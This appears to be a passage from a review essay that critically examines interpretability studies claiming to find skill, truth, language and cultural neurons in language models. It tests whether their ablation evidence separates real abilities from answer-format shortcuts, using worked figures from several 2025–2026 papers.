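Removing shared neurons is the most effective of the three corrections, but it may also discard neurons that several tasks need for reading comprehension or reasoning. All of NeuronLLM's tests used four lettered options, so asking the same questions without options would be a more direct test.

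Testing neurons on unfamiliar questions doesn't distinguish a general skill from a surface pattern if the questions have the same format. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA to find truth neurons, then tested them on TriviaQA, which they converted to two options, and on MMLU, which has four. Zeroing these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 62.4% on TriviaQA and from 61.3% to 53.9% on MMLU, so the effect extends beyond the original questions, but both tests were still multiple-choice.

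OLMo-2-7B, the model that seemed to be guessing on TruthfulQA, fell from 50.8% to 28.1% on MMLU but only from 60.1% to 59.5% on TriviaQA. A loss of truthfulness should have affected both scores, so the pattern would make more sense if the model had trouble choosing among four letters. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MMLU rose slightly.

### Pruning the top scorers to improve accuracy

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, removed the neurons with the highest attribution scores to improve models. They argued that some neurons drive confident predictions through correlations that hold only in certain datasets, and that a model without these neurons has to rely on more general mechanisms. If the highest-scoring neurons were instead behind a general skill, removing them should make a model worse.

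They computed integrated gradients for the highest logit in the model's output, whichever token it belonged to, and averaged them over ten training questions without using the correct answers. Then they pruned the top-scoring 5% to 40% of neurons in one layer at a time and used the correct answers to choose the layer and percentage that gave the highest accuracy on the same ten questions.

The method improved all the results in their main comparison. These are four of them:

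| Model and dataset | Before | Random pruning | Top scorers pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 70.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 44.9% | 44.1% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choice of the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 88.8% | 88.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment on a five-point scale | 42.5% | 42.5% | 52.9% |

The gains are real, because the researchers measured them on separate test sets. They also repeated the BoolQ experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with five random choices of the ten questions, and accuracy varied by only 0.65 points around an average of 82.9%.

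The paper's transfer test is much narrower than its claims about generalisation. On a set of film-review sentences, pruning layer 10 of Llama-2-7B cut the error rate from 20% to 0% on the ten questions, and from 11.1% to 6.5% on the test set. The test questions were new but came from the same dataset. Ali and colleagues also found improvements in other languages, but they selected the neurons and tested the model in the same language each time. None of these tests shows that the pruned neurons improve performance on one dataset and harm it on another, which is what "dataset-specific" should mean.

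The improvement could instead come from correcting a bias toward certain answers. If a model outputs "yes" too often, pruning neurons that promote "yes" will raise its accuracy without improving its reading comprehension. Reporting how often each model gave each answer before and after pruning would help check this.

The target is also a poor measure of a neuron's influence on the answer. Adding 5 to every logit raises the highest logit by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged, so a neuron could score highly without affecting the answer.

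Still, the results are a strong reason not to call a neuron a skill neuron based on its score alone. Pruning the top scorers helped in some layers and hurt in others, and Ali and colleagues could tell which only by measuring accuracy. Balogh's finding that zeroing top scorers in GPT-2 made correct answers more likely supports the same conclusion.

*Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) offers a clearer test of suspected shortcut neurons in models that have seen a benchmark's questions in training. It replaces these neurons' activations with those of the base model, the version from before that training. The score of a model that has seen the questions should then fall to about the base model's, while the score of a model trained on unrelated data should hardly change. Neurons that supported real ability would fail this test, because replacing them would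 also noticeably change the second model's score.

### Sorting and reversing longer lists

Unfamiliar questions can also be harder versions of the ones a model trained on. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort or reverse lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Ye reports that gradients often fail to identify the parts a model needs for the longer lists.

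Ye scored attention heads (the separate units within attention blocks) and whole MLP blocks, not individual neurons. Each four-layer model has 20 of these components, 16 heads and four MLP blocks. A component's score is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, adjusted for the number of weights. This measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, whereas the neuron scores discussed so far estimate the effect of removing an activation.

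Ye then mean-ablated each component and measured the loss of accuracy on longer lists. The rank correlation between gradient and accuracy loss averaged 0.72 over nine training runs on reversal. It averaged only 0.27 over ten runs on sorting, ranging from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages.

The study calls a component a "hidden hero" if it ranks at least six places higher by damage than by gradient, and a "gradient bloat" if the reverse is true. Ye ablated the top two of each kind:

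| Task | Hidden heroes ablated | Gradient bloats ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | −36.4 ± 22.8 points | −10.1 ± 10.4 points |
| Sorting | −13.9 ± 9.4 points | −25.4 ± 23.2 points |

The figure of −36.4 in the abstract comes from reversal, the task on which gradients worked fairly well. On sorting, where they worked badly, ablating the high-gradient components did more damage. The difference on reversal also follows partly from how Ye selected the heroes, which were chosen because ablating them did more damage than expected from their gradients.

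Redundancy seems to explain the sorting result. Ablating one bloat at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, but ablating all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage you would expect from the individual results, but that ratio uses the average loss for a single bloat. There were about 3.5 bloats per run among the attention heads, and their individual losses add up to about 11 points, so the true ratio is probably closer to 4.

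That is still a large discrepancy, and redundancy like that reported for knowledge neurons could make neuron scores misleading in the same way. The study is weaker evidence about generalisation, because Ye measured the damage only on longer lists. The heroes may be just as necessary for lists of the length used in training.

### A last-digit shortcut in multiplication

The scores discussed so far depend on gradients. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used correlations instead and found a neuron that seems to track a shortcut in multiple-choice arithmetic.

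Their method extends *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), which looked for neurons whose activations predict the correct label in classification tasks. That paper kept only the top 2% of these neurons active in nine layers of the model RoBERTa and fixed the rest at constant values. With a prompt trained for the task, the reduced model performed about as well as the full one. A small set of neurons can thus be enough to produce the right labels, whether through a general skill or a shortcut.

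Zhao and colleagues added 20 trainable vectors after each question given to a Qwen 1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained the vectors to improve the model's answers, leaving the model itself unchanged. They then correlated every neuron's activation at these 20 positions with an auxiliary metric, which can be any number assigned to each question. In one experiment, the metric was whether a question involved spatial reasoning or a metaphor. In another, it was whether a pair of sentences encouraged the use of shared words as a shortcut for judging if one followed from the other. In both, the activations of the selected neurons clearly differed between the two types of question.

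For arithmetic, the metric was the model's loss on each question, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Zhao and colleagues looked at the ten questions on which the selected neuron was least active. All were multiplications in which the last digit alone identified the correct option. One asked for 56,510 times 52,373. The product must end in 0, because 0 times 3 is 0, and of the options shown in the paper's shortened example, only 2,959,598,230 does.

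This shortcut works only because the question lists possible answers. If the wrong options had random last digits, checking the last digit would let the model solve about 73% of four-option multiplications ($0.9^3$) without calculating the rest of the product. A researcher who saw only that the neuron's activity correlated with correct answers might have called it a multiplication neuron.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the neuron's activations differ between questions with and without the shortcut. But the shortcut questions are all multiplications, so the neuron may respond partly to multiplication. They didn't ablate the neuron, and they note that their evidence is only correlational. Giving every wrong option the same last digit as the right one would block the shortcut. If the model used the shortcut, its accuracy should then fall, and ablating the neuron should have less effect.

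## Neurons for languages and cultures: output wording and understanding

Languages are a good test for neuron scores because a model can understand a question in Vietnamese and still answer it in English. The surface pattern is also easy to identify, since it is the language the model writes in. The neurons researchers have found for particular languages often affect the output language, but there is less evidence that a model needs them for understanding. A study of cultural knowledge used stricter controls and found neurons whose effect carries over to other languages and another answer format.

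### Choosing neurons by how often they fire

The first widely used method for finding language neurons is not an attribution score, because it ignores the model's output. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through several models and recorded how often each neuron had an activation above zero. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron fires, its score is

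$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron fires mainly for one or two languages. A neuron that fires on 60% of Chinese tokens and 5% of the tokens in each of the other six languages scores 1.23, while one that fires equally often in all seven scores 1.95. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, apart from those that seldom fired in any language.

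In LLaMA-2 70B, this left about 23,000 neurons, with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each language except English, which had 836. The second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the number rises again towards the output. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) notes that most studies report language-specific features in the first and last layers.

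A neuron that fires on Chinese text could recognise Chinese characters, help the model interpret them, or make Chinese characters more likely to come next. In a Chinese article, all three kinds of neuron would fire on mostly the same tokens, so LAPE can't distinguish them.

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) translated the internal state at each layer into tokens. Non-English questions produced mostly English tokens in the middle layers, then mostly non-English ones at the end. They propose that the model interprets the question in the early layers, solves it largely in English, and returns to the original language in the last layers. If so, a neuron near the output could set the language of the reply after the model has worked out what to say. But neurons near the input may well support comprehension. When they deactivated the language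 neurons there, performance on questions about a passage fell by 14% in other languages and stayed stable in English.

### Writing a language and understanding it

Zeroing a language's neurons in LLaMA-2 70B made the model's answers in that language worse. GPT-4's average rating of the Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, compared with 4.18 after zeroing random neurons. These ratings don't separate wording from content, but one published example does. Tang and colleagues asked the model, in simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the top of Mount Everest. With its Chinese neurons zeroed, it replied in a mixture of traditional characters and English but still described standing on the summit and feeling excited. Han and colleagues saw a similar result when they ablated grammar neurons, which introduced grammatical errors but left an explanation of physics correct.

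Raising the neurons' activations to their average for a language also changed the language of the replies much more than their content. The share of replies in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese, while the content ratings changed by less than 0.2 points. Switching the language takes many neurons, and Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controls it.

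The neurons that LAPE selects may be specific to a script more than to a language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote sentences in the Latin alphabet and repeated the LAPE search. In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons selected for the original and rewritten versions overlapped little, typically with a Jaccard index below 0.3. Shuffling the words, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script, changed the selection much less. The low overlap persisted in larger models that could translate the rewritten text fairly well, so a failure to understand it is not the main reason. When Verma and colleagues set the neurons specific to Hindi in its own script to their average activations on English text, the model switched to fluent English.

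In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) more directly compare understanding a language with producing it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on two tasks in English, then tested them in other languages with the LAPE neurons for each test language set to zero. On XNLI, where the model only has to label the relation between two sentences, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. On XQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 9 to 33 points.

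This would be expected if the neurons mostly help to write the language, although finding the right phrase may also require closer reading. The effect also depends on how the neurons are selected. When Mondal and colleagues used a different firing rule, they got largely different sets of neurons, and zeroing those lowered the XQuAD results by at most 5 points.

### CRANE: scoring neurons by their contribution

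Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that frequent firing does not show that a model needs a neuron. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the units that contributed to it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and a neuron's share is its relevance, $R$. Le and Li measured this for many texts in each language and calculated the kurtosis

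$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's mean relevance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a neuron matters far more for a few texts than for the rest. They looked for neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

Kurtosis is a curious criterion because it does not depend on the size of the contributions. A neuron that contributes almost nothing can score highly if its contributions are unevenly spread. But Le and Li use kurtosis only to choose candidate sets of neurons, then test whether the model depends on them by masking them (zero ablation).

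They selected neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in the base version of LLaMA2-7B, then masked the same neurons in both the base and chat versions. Their measure of success, LangSpec-F1, combines two quantities:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \max_{\ell'\neq\ell}\Delta_{\ell'}}, \qquad R_\ell = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2PR_\ell}{P+R_\ell}$$

Here $S_\ell$ is the original score in the target language and $\Delta_\ell$ is the drop in that score after masking, with improvements counted as zero. $P$ compares the drop in the target language with the largest drop in any other, and $R_\ell$ is the share of the original score lost. A mask that does general damage can therefore get a good result without favouring any language. For example, a mask that halved equal scores in three languages would get 0.50, while CRANE's best result on comprehension is 0.47.

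The losses themselves are more informative, and the table gives them in percentage points. Le and Li measured comprehension with a different four-option test in each language: MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese and Belebele for Vietnamese.

| Neurons masked | Base: English | Base: Chinese | Base: Vietnamese | Chat: English | Chat: Chinese | Chat: Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
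| Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 12.0 |

In the base model, the Vietnamese neurons mattered almost as much for the English test as the English neurons. The specificity gaps are about 5 points for English, 8 for Vietnamese and −5 for Chinese. The paper states that CRANE consistently beats random masking on LangSpec-F1, but CRANE's Chinese neuron set scored 0.08, below the 0.15 for random neurons. The LAPE neurons had little effect on any test.

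The strongest result comes from the chat model. Masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered its accuracy from 40.7% to 28.7% in Vietnamese, close to guessing, but only from 47.2% to 44.3% in English. The model could still choose among options and didn't have to write Vietnamese, so these neurons probably support comprehension. However, masking any of the three sets of neurons in this model lowered accuracy most on the Vietnamese test, so that test may simply be more fragile. Belebele has parallel versions in many languages, so using it for all three languages would have removed the difference between the tests.

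For open-ended answers, GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 10. These are the losses in rating points:

| Neurons masked | Base: English | Base: Chinese | Base: Vietnamese | Chat: English | Chat: Chinese | Chat: Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.59 | 1.13 | 0.40 | 2.04 | 2.39 | 3.77 |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Vietnamese | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 2.07 |

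The base model's Vietnamese answers started at a rating of 1.93, so they had little room to fall. But even as a share of the rating above the minimum, masking the Vietnamese neurons hurt the English answers more, lowering them by half and the Vietnamese answers by less than a quarter. In the chat model, masking the same neurons lowered the Vietnamese rating by 2.07 and barely changed the English rating. Masking the English neurons lowered the Vietnamese rating by nearly twice as much, which weakens the case that the Vietnamese neurons are specific to Vietnamese. The ratings are also ambiguous, because a low one could mean that the model replied in the wrong language, replied incoherently or misunderstood the question.

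### Changing the output language of chat models

If language neurons mainly control the output language, activating those for the desired language should help a model that replies in the wrong one. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on four instruction-tuned models, with prompts that named the desired language. They ranked neurons by how well each neuron's average activation distinguished that language from others. They then set the 1,000 neurons at each end of the ranking to their median activation on texts in that language.

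The paper reports an average reduction of 0.83% in replies in an undesired language and a 0.1% gain in performance, measured by overlap with a reference answer. Averaging the individual results gives a larger reduction of about 2.5 percentage points, but most of it comes from one model, BLOOMZ, in Japanese. BLOOMZ's share of replies in the wrong language fell from 72% to 25% on questions and from 85% to 46% on news summaries. For Indonesian summaries, the share rose from 13% to 34%. Llama2-Chat 7B wrote all its summaries of Japanese articles in the wrong language, and the intervention corrected only 2% of them.

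The neurons usually made words in the desired language more likely, but often not enough to make them the model's top prediction. Tang and colleagues had steered a base model, which had no training in following instructions. Steering of the same strength may have less effect on a chat model that strongly tends to answer in another language. Some models also had little room to improve. Llama 3 8B already answered almost every Spanish, French, Hindi and Indonesian question in the right language.

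The intervention also changed what the models said. On Japanese questions, 19% of Llama 3's replies moved closer in meaning to the reference answer and 18% moved further away. Only 7% of its replies had been in the wrong language, so most of these changes did not come from switching languages. Xie and colleagues conclude that language neurons also affect content. They may be right, but they don't report whether overwriting 2,000 random neurons would change the content just as much.

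### Cultural knowledge without the country's name

Questions about a culture usually name the country, so a neuron could score highly just because it responds to that name. Yamamoto and colleagues tried to exclude such neurons. They used BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in 16 cultures, such as what preschool children in the UK commonly eat as a snack. They scored neurons in MLP and attention blocks on three topics (food, work and sport) and kept three others for testing.

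For each neuron, Yamamoto and colleagues took the highest activation-times-gradient score at any position in the prompt, because only some tokens carry cultural content. They gave more weight to questions that the model answered confidently. To exclude neurons that only help with the task, they removed the question from the prompts, leaving the options and instructions, and subtracted the scores on these shorter prompts. To exclude neurons for country names, they wrote a reading test called CountryRC and discarded the neurons that scored in the top 1% on it. In one passage from the test, Matthew applies for internships in two countries and only one company replies, and the question is which country he went to.

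As in the search for truth neurons, the subtraction probably removes only part of a format neuron's score, because the answer should be less likely without the question. Giving more weight to confident answers makes this worse. If the answer's probability is 0.6 with the question and 0.3 without it, a neuron that raises the log probability equally in both cases keeps three quarters of its score instead of half. The subtraction still helped. When Yamamoto and colleagues left it out for Gemma 3 12B, ablating the neurons made performance on CommonsenseQA, a general knowledge test, fall by 10 points instead of 5, while performance on cultural questions fell by about the same amount either way.

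The CountryRC filter made a large difference in two models. With it, accuracy on CountryRC stayed at 96% in Llama 3.1 8B and 100% in phi-4 after the selected neurons were ablated. Without it, ablation lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B and to 0.1% in phi-4. These last two scores are so far below chance that they suggest the models had stopped producing valid answers. The filter seems to have excluded neurons for the answer format from the selection, as well as neurons for country names.

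Fewer than 1% of the neurons remained. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after zeroing them. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and guessing gives 50%.

| Model | BLEnD, new topics | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64 → 38 | 78 → 62 | 80 → 75 | 75 → 73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61 → 40 | 81 → 70 | 81 → 79 | 91 → 91 |
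| Qwen3 14B | 66 → 36 | 77 → 57 | 82 → 75 | 71 → 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 → 32 | 71 → 37 | 77 → 52 | 64 → 49 |
| phi-4 | 64 → 35 | 78 → 58 | 80 → 71 | 89 → 86 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58 → 35 | 72 → 57 | 80 → 72 | 75 → 70 |

Random neurons changed the BLEnD results by less than 3 points on average. In five of the models, performance fell much more on cultural questions than on the general tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons clearly mattered for other things too.

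CommonsenseQA also has lettered options, so a loss of the answer format can't explain the results in the other five models. But the neurons could be involved in recalling less common facts of any kind. On average, performance fell more on CommonsenseQA, which draws more on stored knowledge, than on QNLI, which a model can answer from the text in the prompt. Questions about chemistry or sports records would have been a useful comparison.

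Yamamoto and colleagues also tested the neurons on short-answer questions in the 13 languages of the cultures concerned. Zeroing the neurons reduced average accuracy from 46% to 34%, while zeroing random neurons reduced it to 44%. This is good evidence against a surface pattern, because they had selected the neurons using English multiple-choice questions. The effect was smaller than on the multiple-choice questions, though. Gemma 3 12B lost two thirds of its above-chance accuracy on those questions but only a sixth of its correct short answers. A test with non-cultural questions in the same languages would show how much of the short-answer loss was specific to culture.

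They also selected neurons for eight individual countries. Ablating a country's neurons hurt performance most on questions about that country, averaged over the models, and often affected questions about related cultures. Ablating the neurons for Mexico, for instance, had its second-largest effect on questions about Spain. All these questions were in English, so the output language can't explain the pattern.

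Neurons chosen by firing frequency did not have this effect. Yamamoto and colleagues tried to replicate CAPE, a method that selects neurons that fire on texts about a culture and then drops any that are also language neurons. In Gemma 3 12B, dropping the language neurons left only 60 of 412 neurons for Danish culture and 80 of 477 for German. Neither the language neurons nor the culture neurons had much effect on cultural questions in English, with or without the overlap. The researchers suspect that most of CAPE's culture neurons are really language neurons. The original study used the base version of the model, which may account for some of the difference.

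The cultural study changed the language and the answer format together, and the language-neuron studies mostly kept the question and answer in the same language. A fuller test would ablate the neurons and vary the question and answer languages independently. A model that has lost only the ability to write Vietnamese should still answer Vietnamese questions in English, and one that has lost only the ability to understand Vietnamese should still answer English questions in Vietnamese.

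## Ablating the neurons of an unrelated task: six tasks compared

Li and Subramani ablated the top neurons of six tasks in turn and measured the loss of accuracy on all six. A task lost 27 to 29 percentage points more accuracy when they ablated its own neurons than when they ablated another task's. This specificity could come from the skills the tasks need or from how their answers look, because the tasks differ in both. The paper's tables suggest that many of the neurons behind its science questions matter for any question with lettered options.

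### The tasks and the circuits

The experiments used 1,000 examples of each task and five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. They paired each prompt with one that had a different correct answer.

| Task | What the model must do | Form of the answer | What changes in the partner prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Work out "47 + 63 =" | Number | The whole sum |
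| Boolean Logic | Evaluate "true and (false or true) =" | "true" or "false" | One element, which flips the result |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Name the person who receives something | Name | The two people swap roles |
| CopyColors | Pick the colour that the prompt gives for an object | Option letter | The order of the options |
| ARC Easy | Answer a school science question | Option letter | The order of the options |
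| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder science question | Option letter | The order of the options |

Li and Subramani scored units with two variants of attribution patching, using the log probability of the correct answer as the target. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with a signal based on layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique CRANE is based on.

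They applied both methods to individual neurons and to whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks). The models have between 234 and 1,188 components each. In the main experiments, an example's circuit is the top 10% of units on that example, and the task's circuit is every unit that appears in the circuits of at least half of the examples.

They then set the task's circuit to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size outside the circuit. For components, the random set also had the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but for neurons it was not matched by layer.

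### Recurrence and specificity

Component circuits recur across examples far more than neuron circuits do. Under EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of an example's component circuit belonged to the task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the median was 3.9% under EAP-IG and 4.5% under RelP.

Specificity showed the opposite pattern. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Necessity is the accuracy lost to ablation minus the loss from random ablation, divided by the original accuracy. The specificity gaps are in percentage points.

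| Circuit | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The EAP-IG component circuits passed the random control easily, yet ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own.

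This lack of specificity is almost unavoidable in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components is about 24 units. An MLP block contains 9,216 neurons, so it will usually score higher than a single attention head, and EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks for the circuits. The circuits for any two tasks therefore had to share most of their components.

Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. This usually hurt other tasks as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. Addition was the exception. Ablating its components cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

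The neuron gap varied between models. Under EAP-IG, it was 43.5 points in Qwen3 4B and 19.9 in the base Llama model. It also shrank as the circuits grew. When each example's circuit contained the top 30% of neurons, the average gap fell to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP.

### Skill or form of answer

Neurons that make numbers or letters more likely in general do not fully explain the gap. Both scores multiply by the activation difference between two prompts that call for the same kind of answer. Neuron F from the "3+4=" example, which promotes all digits, would be equally active on both prompts and score zero. As further evidence, the gap was larger with mean ablation, even though this uses averages from the task being tested and so leaves any constant push towards option letters in place.

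Neurons that write out a particular answer are harder to exclude. Neuron W, which promotes "7" once the model has worked out the sum, would be active on one prompt and not on the other. The consensus rule removes such neurons from some tasks and may keep them in others. This is an inference from the design, not a finding of the paper:

- In Addition and IOI, the answers vary so much that a neuron for one number or one name would rarely make the list.
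- In the multiple-choice tasks, a neuron for "B" changes its activation whenever B is correct in either prompt of a pair. If the letters are equally common, that is half of the pairs, which is exactly the threshold.
- In Boolean Logic, a neuron for "true" changes in every pair.

Addition therefore provides the best evidence of a skill. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the neuron circuit for addition removed all of the model's accuracy on the task, and neurons that recur in half of the problems can't each produce just one particular sum. They might still respond to properties of the result, such as its size or last digit, and help to produce it.

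The multiple-choice results are more ambiguous. In the same model, ablating the circuits of CopyColors and the two ARC tasks reduced accuracy on each task by 55% to 72% of its original value. The model originally got 100%, 82% and 57% right, so dropping to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative loss of 75%, 70% and 56%. The observed losses are what one would expect if the model still answered with a letter but picked it nearly at random. It could have lost either the knowledge needed to answer or the ability to connect an answer to its letter.

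### Science questions and coloured boxes

The neuron circuits of ARC Easy and ARC Challenge had a Jaccard index of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19. The two ARC tasks share both science knowledge and answer format, so their overlap could reflect either one.

CopyColors has the same multiple-choice format as ARC but requires no science knowledge. A typical question states that a box is brown and asks what colour it is. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), it is meant to isolate the ability to answer multiple-choice questions from knowledge of any subject. If the ARC neurons mainly handled lettered options, they should also be in the CopyColors circuit, but the Jaccard index is at most 0.19, so they don't seem to be.

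But the circuits differ far too much in size for the index to show this. In Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the circuit for CopyColors has 6,874 neurons, the one for ARC Easy has 460 and the one for ARC Challenge has 173. Even if the CopyColors circuit contained every ARC Challenge neuron, the index would be only $173/6874 \approx 0.03$.

Li and Subramani also list how many neurons each circuit shares with the other five on average, and these figures give a minimum for the overlap. Multiplying each average by five and adding up gives 1,875 shared neurons for the three multiple-choice tasks and 890 for the other three. If $M$ is the number shared by pairs of multiple-choice tasks, $O$ the number shared by pairs of other tasks, and $C$ the number shared by mixed pairs, then

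$$(2M + C) - (2O + C) = 1875 - 890 = 985$$

so $M = O + 492.5$, and $M$ is at least about 492. The two ARC circuits can share at most 173 neurons with each other. The remaining 320 or so must be neurons that one of the ARC circuits shares with CopyColors.

The two ARC circuits total 633 neurons, counting a neuron twice if it is in both. At least half of them are therefore also in the CopyColors circuit, compared with about 3% expected by chance. In the other four models, the same calculation gives a minimum of roughly a quarter to a half.

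Some of this overlap may reflect the size of the CopyColors circuit, which would include many neurons that matter for all kinds of tasks. Still, many of the "ARC neurons" also influence answers to questions that require no science. Across tasks, these neurons could be matching an answer to its letter or writing that letter out.

The specificity gap can't settle this question because it averages the damage from all five other circuits. A more informative test would compare ARC's loss after ablating the CopyColors neurons with its loss after ablating the same number of Addition neurons. Researchers could also use the ARC prompts with random option letters in *MIB* (2025), the benchmark that supplied these questions, to check which neurons still score highly when the answer is "H" instead of "B".

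### Why so few neurons recur

Li and Subramani conclude that neuron circuits are too fine-grained to characterise a task as a whole. They suggest that a circuit may be better thought of as a fuzzy set that varies with the input.

The clearest example is IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged even though IOI neurons recurred more often than those of most other tasks. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's internal state into more interpretable parts. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely.

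Their explanation is that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. This is a clear case of a consensus rule finding a surface pattern in the prompt. Otherwise, features were not much better than neurons. In this model, an average of 17.3% of an example's circuit recurred with features and 9.4% with neurons, but the specificity gaps were almost the same.

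A model may also use different mechanisms for different examples of a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found a circuit of components for each of 32 variants of four tasks and tested whether the circuit for one variant could reproduce the model's behaviour on another. The circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a given box. The circuit for the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on questions about that object, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

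However, different circuits can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

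Rai and colleagues' results also show that overlap is a weak guide to whether circuits transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. Both studies examined connections between components, so their results may not carry over to neurons, but the same test would be useful for neurons too. Researchers could ablate the neurons found on one half of a task's examples and measure the damage on the other half, even if the two halves share few neurons.

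Some of the variation comes from the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that importance scores vary between inputs even when researchers measure each effect exactly, and that averaging over a limited sample and applying a cut-off turns small fluctuations into different circuits. The top 10% also includes about 24,000 neurons per example in Gemma 2 2B, and most of those near the bottom of that list probably have little effect. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons to control subject–verb agreement.

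High recurrence, however, does not show that a model has a skill. Li and Subramani tracked component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, using a stricter rule that required a component to appear in 95% of examples. Recurrence was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and then declined. At that stage, the model could not yet do most of the tasks and was still close to chance on Addition, CopyColors and ARC.

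### Two methods, different neurons

EAP-IG and RelP produced similar specificity gaps from largely different neurons. The Jaccard index between the two methods' neuron circuits for the same task averaged 0.16, which is equivalent to sharing about 28% of their neurons if the circuits are equally large. Only Addition exceeded 0.3 in any model, reaching 0.32 to 0.43.

Unequal circuit sizes again lower the index. For ARC Challenge in Qwen3 4B, EAP-IG selected 276 neurons and RelP selected 1,902, so the index could not have exceeded 0.15. But the size difference can't explain the disagreement on Addition in Gemma 2 2B, where the circuits had 851 and 937 neurons.

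The methods may agree much better about the very top of the ranking. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons on a grammatical task in Pythia-1B. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. Agreement was lower further down, even between two similar versions of RelP, which differ in whether the gradient passes through later MLPs. They shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

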